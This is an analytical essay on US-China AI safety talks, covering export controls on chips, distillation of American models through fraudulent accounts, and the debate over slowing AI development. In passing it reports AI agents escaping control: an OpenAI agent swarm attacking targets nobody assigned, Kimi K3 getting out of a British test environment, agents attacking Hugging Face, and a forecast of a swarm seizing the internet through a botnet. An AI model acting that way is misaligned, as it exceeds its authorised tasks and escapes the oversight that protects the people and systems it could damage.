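The odd wording of the press release reflects a quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Investigators suspect it of passing some of the chips to China. Several officials wanted to add the company to the Entity List of companies that exporters cannot supply without a special licence. Curi and Caputo reported that Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November why Megaspeed was not on the list, and that Lutnick said he would look into it. The Commerce Department denied the conversation took place.

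Bessent then complained publicly, telling CNBC on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen" and that his deputy had been pushing for the listing for months, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Megaspeed had said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports. The Justice Department is investigating. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lost his job for a time over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation.

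Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. Curi and Caputo also found that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List for more than a year. If the sources are right, the administration was already letting trade relations with Beijing determine how strictly it enforced chip controls. Trump similarly put off tougher chip limits before Shenzhen. Asked about the divisions in his administration, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

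The quarrel has made Bessent, who leads the safety talks, the cabinet member most publicly identified with stricter chip controls. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since the Megaspeed scandal because the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to". That would help explain why no November session is known to have taken place. But Chinese officials had known for months that Bessent was in charge of the talks, so their uncertainty may have been more about whether he could still offer them anything.

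### Beijing's reply

On 17 November the Commerce Ministry said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quotes the Foreign Ministry as calling the rule "economic coercion". Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in its reported remarks.

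China's strongest means of retaliation is restricting exports of minerals that the United States needs for semiconductors, satellites and weapons. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 China responded to Biden's chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban after the Busan meeting, and on 24 November, a week after its threat over the new rule, it extended the suspension by two months.

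Beijing responded with restraint but could still restrict mineral exports. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that Chinese exporters still need licences and still may not supply the American military. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to hold off on new rare earth controls because they would end the truce, and that staying on good terms with Trump was its best chance of preventing more chip limits.

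The two governments have retaliated against each other's restrictions before. In September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, and both sides suspended their measures under the trade truce. By linking minerals to export controls, Beijing got the blacklist extension lifted, at least for a while.

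The next few months bring several deadlines:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | Lutnick testifies to a Senate committee, according to press reports |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires, with China's pause on further rare earth controls |
| 19 January | Companies' last chance to comment on the remote access rule |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the minerals ban ends |
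| 17 February | Foreign data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit need licences |

Beijing will therefore have to decide about the minerals before it knows how many of those licences Washington will grant. A bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment could provoke Beijing sooner. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions would probably be "a pretty big red line".

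### Copied models

Distillation lets a company with fewer chips skip some of the work of building a model. For example, it might give an American model 100,000 mathematics problems and train its own model to imitate the worked solutions. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have, so Anthropic probably could not have found the campaign by checking accounts one at a time.

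On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that it named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described which American systems each had copied and why, for example to improve at mathematics or code review. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advised American developers to alter their models' answers to suspicious requests and to share what they learned with one another.

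China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide and that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The comparison is weak, because Chinese developers generally publish their models under licences that allow distillation, while American companies forbid it. The ministry's complaint about broad geographic restrictions in American user agreements was stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in China, so a Chinese laboratory has no permitted way to buy even ordinary access. The ministry also said the charge had no basis in law. The advisory itself describes violations of terms of use, which are normally a matter for a civil court.

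In July the ministry had made another argument, that Chinese and American frontier models come out too close together for copying to explain the Chinese ones, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The close release dates suggest that Chinese companies can do a lot themselves. But they don't rule out copying, because a developer can train on answers from another company's model late in the training process.

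American officials have not been entirely consistent either. On the day of the advisory, Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to the Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In April, Kratsios had argued that the abilities of copied models might not last as American companies got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If they are right, distillation threatens American companies' profits more than it threatens the American lead in AI.

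Copying a model could still make AI more dangerous. A company that copies a model's skill at finding software flaws does not acquire the staff and programs that watch the original for abuse. If it then publishes the copy as an open-weight model, criminals can use the skill without that supervision, even if the copy is a year behind. This part of the complaint belongs in talks on AI security and the loss of sales in trade talks, but the advisory gives American negotiators a reason to raise both at once.

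According to Xinhua, China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation, and said in the same statement that it was willing to hold the AI dialogue. The New York talks went ahead.

### The case for separation

Supporters of separation argue that both countries gain from AI safety, but that they want opposite things on chips and may never agree about them. Work on safety, in their view, should therefore not wait for an agreement on chips.

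Both countries would probably gain from an agreement on dangers such as a runaway agent or a gang attacking payment systems, but they may not gain equally. For example, a rule that delayed dangerous open-weight releases would hurt Chinese companies more. A government that believes it is in a race may turn down an agreement that would benefit both countries if it would benefit its rival more.

Chips generally divide the two countries, since Washington wants to slow Chinese AI and Beijing wants it to catch up. The H200 is an exception, because Washington will license it and hardly anyone in China is ordering it. Americans also disagree about chips. Lutnick reportedly resisted limits that Bessent wanted, and Huang, who opposes strict controls, got his job at Nvidia back on 23 November with Trump's help.

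Even if both claims hold, safety talks can succeed while the quarrel over chips continues only if each government is willing to keep the two apart. The Cold War offers some encouragement. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed limits on nuclear missiles while the United States and its allies still refused to sell the Soviet bloc a long list of advanced goods, including many computers. More recently, Chinese officials went to New York days after the distillation advisory, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety on the day the remote access rule took effect.

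There is also evidence that the separation may be failing. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, even though climate change is a clear shared danger. No AI session is known to have taken place since the November rule, as one would expect if the separation were failing, though a gap of a few weeks proves little.

Keeping chips out of the safety talks also suits Washington better than Beijing. The export controls stay in force while the two sides discuss safety, so the Americans lose nothing by leaving chips for later. Chinese officials could accept the whole argument for separation and still object to an agenda that leaves out chips but includes the copying of models, which the Americans had planned to raise.

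The argument still seems right to me for modest measures. A warning about escaped agents is useful to both countries no matter which chips Nvidia is allowed to sell, and waiting for a settlement on chips could take decades.

### Where chips and safety meet

More ambitious measures are harder to separate from chips. The scientists who drew up the red lines in Beijing in 2024 wanted governments to register training runs above a certain size. Checking such a register requires knowing where large numbers of chips are and who is using them. American export rules now require much of this information. H200 exporters must list remote users in China and several other countries, and sellers to foreign data centres must find out who owns their customers.

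The United States collects information on where chips go in order to keep restricted ones from Chinese companies, so Beijing has little reason to help. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A chip that reports its location could help verify a safety agreement, but it could also help American officials find smuggled chips. Chinese officials would probably accept such a chip only if the United States promised not to use the data for export enforcement, a promise American officials would be unlikely to make.

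The controls also affect who can build a dangerous model, mainly by restricting the training of the largest ones. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A Chinese company renting 750 such chips, roughly the new limit on rented computing power, could therefore train a model of that size in about five months without the data centre needing a licence. Frontier models in 2026 need far more computing power, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training them.

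Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. A criminal group with a downloaded model could do a lot of harm with a few dozen rented chips, far below the limit. The November rule can delay a Chinese company in building an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, but it does almost nothing to stop attackers from using the model once the company has published it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone. Lawfare describes the resulting arrangement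 as a licensing system in practice, although Trump's June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The episode weakens the American case for keeping export controls off the agenda. Washington had used them to decide whether people could access a frontier model, which is close to the question Chinese officials had asked about the release of future models. The November rule has since abolished a Biden-era control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, which the government had never enforced. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask what Washington would do the next time it was worried about a model, and an American negotiator could hardly answer without mentioning export controls.

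The same officials also deal with both AI talks and chips. Bessent's department helped write the chip rule, and China's Commerce Ministry announces dates for the AI dialogue and threatens retaliation over chips. These officials can leave chips off a written agenda, but each side will know what the other did about chips the week before.

### Trading chips for safety

Linkage would mean giving up the attempt to keep export controls out of the talks and offering Beijing chips in return for safety commitments. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, applies a version of the idea to a wider group of countries. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use their control over chips to stop non-members from undercutting them.

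Linking chip sales to safety commitments is attractive because Beijing has wanted chips and Washington can withhold them. The United States got no safety commitments when it opened H200 sales in January, which a supporter of linkage would call a wasted opportunity. But the shortage of orders suggests that Beijing would not have conceded much for H200s. It would probably want Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment, and Trump has suggested that Blackwell sales could be possible in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced. Beijing might concede more to get them early if it expects a long wait, but it has no reason to concede anything for chips it expects to get soon.

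Supporters of strict controls would refuse the trade altogether. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants the government to revoke Chinese companies' access to chips they obtained unlawfully and to tighten the controls further. Someone who sees Chinese computing power itself as the danger will not agree to increase it in return for a promise. Congress may not allow the trade either. Democrats won both chambers in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that they were signalling a push for stricter chip controls.

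Chinese officials have their own reason to refuse safety conditions in return for chips. They regard the export controls as illegitimate, and accepting would concede that Washington had a right to attach conditions to chip sales.

Another objection is that linkage can spoil cooperation that would have happened anyway. Beijing already has good reasons to warn Washington about escaped agents. If it learned that it could trade such warnings for chips, it might withhold the warnings until it received some. American linkage has backfired before. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the condition and abandoned its trade agreement with Washington. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

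Timing is also a problem, because Beijing could break a promise after receiving chips that Washington cannot take back. Suppose, with invented figures, that Washington offers four shipments of chips if Chinese companies delay their most dangerous open-weight releases. Each shipment is worth $100 million to China beyond what it pays, and breaking the promise is worth $150 million. If all the chips arrive at once, China can then break the promise and gain $150 million without losing anything. If they arrive one shipment at a time, breaking the promise after the first would cost China the other three, worth $300 million, so it does better to wait. After the last shipment China has nothing left to lose, so the two sides would have to agree on new shipments well before then.

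The arrangement works only if Washington can see whether China is keeping its promise. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. Inspectors monitored the site and the freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment elsewhere. Publishing an open-weight model would be as visible as restarting the reactor. Like the uranium work, careless testing before a model's release or an army's use of drones without human control would be hard to detect. If Washington ever trades chips for safety commitments, a delay in open-weight releases is the one most worth seeking.

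## Arguments for and against the talks

Some supporters of the talks point to dangers that threaten both countries, and Bessent argues that the United States is in a position to talk because it leads in AI. Sceptics in Washington think the talks may help Beijing, while sceptics in China see them as a way to hold China back. Several heads of AI companies want the two governments to go further and slow AI down.

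### A danger to both countries

On the eve of the May summit, Singer argued that the United States and China would both gain from talking, however hard they compete elsewhere. In his view, a model built in either country can cause catastrophic harm in the other, so neither government can contain the worst misuse alone. Both governments, he said, have begun to accept that the most extreme risks are real, and they can compare ways of testing models without giving away secrets. He thought a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry was neither realistic nor desirable, and he wanted American developers to advise the officials so that nobody revealed something valuable by mistake.

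Twenty-nine House Democrats argued for talks in a letter to Bessent and Rubio on 18 September, calling the two nations "vulnerable to the same AI risks" (Anews, *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China*, 2026). James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

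Beijing starts from the same premise but asks for more. In September, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that AI "bears on the well-being of all humanity" and called for its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Singer wants guardrails against the worst risks, whereas "open and inclusive" development could also include access to American technology. Xiao Qian of CISS is closer to Singer because she thinks the two countries can work on safety while distrusting each other.

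The two countries do not face quite "the same AI risks", however. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). American officials would not want to help the Communist Party protect its ideology. But both governments worry about hacking, pathogens and runaway agents, which is enough for an agenda.

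A more serious objection is that Washington could remove much of the danger without Beijing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running at an American company, and no conversation with Chinese officials would have stopped them. How much the talks can add depends on how much of the danger comes from Chinese models. Suppose, with invented figures, that American models have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that harms both countries, and that careful testing would halve the risk from either country's models:

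| Yearly chance of a disaster | If Chinese models are as risky (10%) | If Chinese models are less risky (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country acts | 19% | 11.8% |
| Only the US acts | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| Both act | 9.8% | 6% |

Chinese action removes almost five percentage points in the first case but only about one in the second. The first case has become more realistic. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment, and Washington can't withdraw a Chinese open-weight model from the internet. The argument from shared danger therefore gets stronger as Chinese models improve.

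### Talking from a position of strength

Bessent's argument depends on the United States being ahead of China in AI. Under this argument, the lead gives Beijing a reason to listen and lets Washington set much of the agenda, and the United States risks little by exchanging information. Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a sentence in which he both asserted American leadership and offered to discuss shared risks. After the New York talks, he said he wanted "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers", according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC.

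Trump also reasons from the US lead in AI, but he concludes that the United States should not open up its AI work to China. He and Bessent agree only if Bessent uses "transparency" to mean sharing alerts and general methods, but nothing that would help China build a better model.

Trump said the US lead over China in AI was a year or a year and a half, and that some people thought it was two years, according to CBS News. Most other estimates are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several from the autumn, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, made another in the spring.

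| 2026 | Who made the estimate | How far Chinese models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| April | NIST | About eight months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| September | Mozilla | Three to six months (open-weight models in general) |
| Early October | Bloomberg Intelligence | 3 per cent on a test called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year |
| Autumn | Epoch AI | Six to seven months (GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5) |
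| Late November | Artificial Analysis | 47 points against 65 (Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Fable 5.2) |

The October figure suggests near equality and the late November figure a wide gap, but they measure different things. The October figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Scores above 80 out of 100 leave little room to show a difference between the leading models. The November figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests and recently changed them in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 after the October comparison.

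Estimates in months are easier to interpret, and most are consistent with an American lead of about half a year. That lead may be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent chips and to distill American models. All these comparisons use released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true lead could be longer.

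If the American lead shrank, part of Bessent's argument would no longer hold. Technical exchanges would become riskier, because a rival that is close to building a model learns more from any detail about it. Beijing would also have less reason to accept American terms. But Chinese models would be more dangerous, so Washington would gain more from Chinese warnings and careful Chinese testing. A shrinking lead is therefore a reason to start talks soon and to begin with the least sensitive subjects.

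Some people would rather the United States widen its AI lead over China before negotiating. Amodei argues that extending the lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends extending the lead, to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

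If Washington postpones the talks, it may lose its advantage in chips before they begin. *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Harding, 2026), cites analysts who give the United States 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry with enough computing power. If they are right, Washington would be negotiating from a weaker position after the delay. Beijing could make the same calculation and decide to wait.

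### Sceptics in Washington

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said in May that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details.

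In June, Harding predicted in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* that China would go on hacking American infrastructure whatever the presidents agreed. He also noted that the Americans who went to Beijing had orders to throw away everything they received there, probably for fear of espionage. In September he advised officials to doubt that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". He did not oppose the Washington summit, but he wanted to judge it by whether China kept its earlier promises. He also thought that regular meetings between leaders did not prove stability, which should mean an end to Chinese coercion.

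Sceptics argue that Beijing will break promises when nobody can catch it, and that promises about AI are hard to check. Journalists, courts and Congress make it harder for an American government to cheat in secret, so in the sceptics' view an agreement would mainly restrain the United States. They also argue that even without an agreement, Beijing could use the talks to learn about American models, gain standing as an equal, or delay new restrictions.

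There is little public evidence so far that China has gained information from the talks. The companies hold the most sensitive material and can refuse to share it. Semafor reports that Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The talks have given Beijing some standing, since Bessent now speaks of the top two AI powers, but Beijing already had most of that standing because of Chinese models.

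The concern that the talks delay US restrictions has more support. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, but his officials still issued the remote access rule, so the talks evidently did not give Beijing a veto over US restrictions.

Promises about drones or secret testing are hard to verify, which is a good reason to distrust them, but much of the dialogue doesn't involve such promises. If China warns that AI agents are spreading through certain servers, American engineers can check those servers. The demand for verification is also partly a reason to talk, because two governments can't arrange to inspect each other without discussing how.

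The day before Xi's visit to the White House, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*. They asked him to seek a formal agreement with China on testing and to discuss technical ways of checking compliance, citing the nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union as a model. Those treaties show that bitter rivals can agree on inspections, but they don't show how to inspect AI.

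### Sceptics in China

Some Chinese commentators think Washington wants talks because it is afraid of losing its lead. Asia Times (2026) found this view in state media in July, shortly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. Bessent and these commentators give opposite explanations for the talks, but American officials may well have had both reasons, since they believed they were ahead and also worried that Chinese models were catching up.

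Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, predicted that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He argued that Washington would concede nothing on technology or export controls, the issues China cares about most, and would use the talks to write global rules that keep other countries permanently behind. He also saw Trump's friendliness as a tactic for the midterm elections and expected the policy of containing China to become more obvious afterward.

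Chen's first prediction was fairly accurate, since the September agreement commits neither country to any limit on its models. His prediction about the elections is harder to judge. Washington did restrict remote access to chips less than two weeks after the vote, but the Megaspeed affair explains this at least as well. Even after the election, Trump went to Shenzhen and continued to praise Xi.

Chinese companies have been wary too. In July, several refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress, who arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that observers saw the refusals as a sign of a new approach to technology diplomacy. But the companies had good reason to avoid questions from people who might recommend sanctions against them, so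 the refusals are weak evidence of what they think of official talks.

The charge of containment doesn't fit an incident channel very well, because a warning about runaway agents does nothing to keep China behind. The charge fits a rule against releasing dangerous open-weight models much better, since the burden would fall mostly on Chinese companies. The Chinese government seems to have made a similar distinction. Its officials pressed for an AI result before the September summit, but it angrily rejected a proposal to slow AI down.

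### Calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made that proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build more advanced AI, known as recursive self-improvement. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had given it. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

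He argued that a delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can now learn from models what can go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted training to continue, but with enough time for companies to make each model safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

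Amodei's plan starts with evaluators inside companies, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with China. The Indian Express reports that he would begin with narrow deals with Beijing, such as tests before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) notes that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of development.

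If Amodei is right, the official talks leave out the most important subject. An incident channel would let Washington tell Beijing that a swarm had escaped, but it would not give anyone more time to prevent it. Van Hollen and his colleagues came closer to addressing Amodei's concern when they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

Both governments rejected the idea on 14 September. Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Global Times had already described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Trump feared that a slowdown would help China, while Beijing feared that it would hold China back. They were probably picturing different slowdowns. China would gain if only American companies slowed down, but it would remain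 behind if both countries slowed down while the chip controls stayed in force.

Amodei's essay gives Beijing some grounds for its suspicion. He wants to maintain the export controls and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", a phrase Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore proposes that Washington threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual agreement, which is a harsher form of linkage than offering chips.

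Amodei's language about China may also hinder talks. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser wrote that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The study didn't cover political leaders, who are used to meeting despite insulting each other.

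Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), he welcomed the incident channel but called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and that fear of China is therefore a weaker reason to hurry.

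The size of their lead limits how much time American companies could gain for safety work by slowing down alone. If they were eight months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, the Chinese companies would catch up after 16 months. In that time the American companies would make eight months' worth of progress, so they would gain eight months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same amount of time. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which is more than most estimates of the lead would allow, so he needs either a larger lead or Chinese cooperation. If Trump's estimate of the lead is right, American companies could carry out much of the slowdown he refuses without falling behind.

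Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because people who always want a larger lead will never think it is time to slow down.

### The facts in dispute

The calculation above assumes that Chinese companies would maintain their pace if American companies slowed down. But if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, as American security agencies claim, they would soon have less to copy and would slow down too. That would weaken Trump's case against slowing down, though the agencies have not drawn that conclusion.

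The evidence on China's dependence on American technology is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is struggling with stronger American defences against distillation. But Bloomberg Intelligence credits China's gains to growing expertise and to researchers who get more out of Chinese hardware. Without American technology, Chinese companies would probably slow somewhat but not stop.

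People also disagree about how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Fist and colleagues find good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this will accelerate progress or whether it will cause severe harm. They would prepare now and slow the riskiest research only if it crossed a threshold set in advance. Amodei's botnet forecast is more specific, since his six to 12 months end between March and September 2027. If no model can do this by September 2027, the case for urgency will be weaker.

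For now, the evidence favours those who doubt that a slowdown could be verified. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Amodei himself thinks a full global pause would be very hard to verify. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not fully kept the promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. American companies that hold back from evaluators they invited would show far less to inspectors from Beijing, and Chinese companies would be no more open with American inspectors.

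It is also uncertain how firmly Beijing opposes a slowdown. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's reaction reflects its rivalry with Washington and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Chinese regulators were already warning about escaping agents two weeks before Guo complained of fearmongering, so the government doesn't regard all such fears as invented. But no Chinese official is known to have said what evidence would justify slowing down, and Trump hasn't said either.
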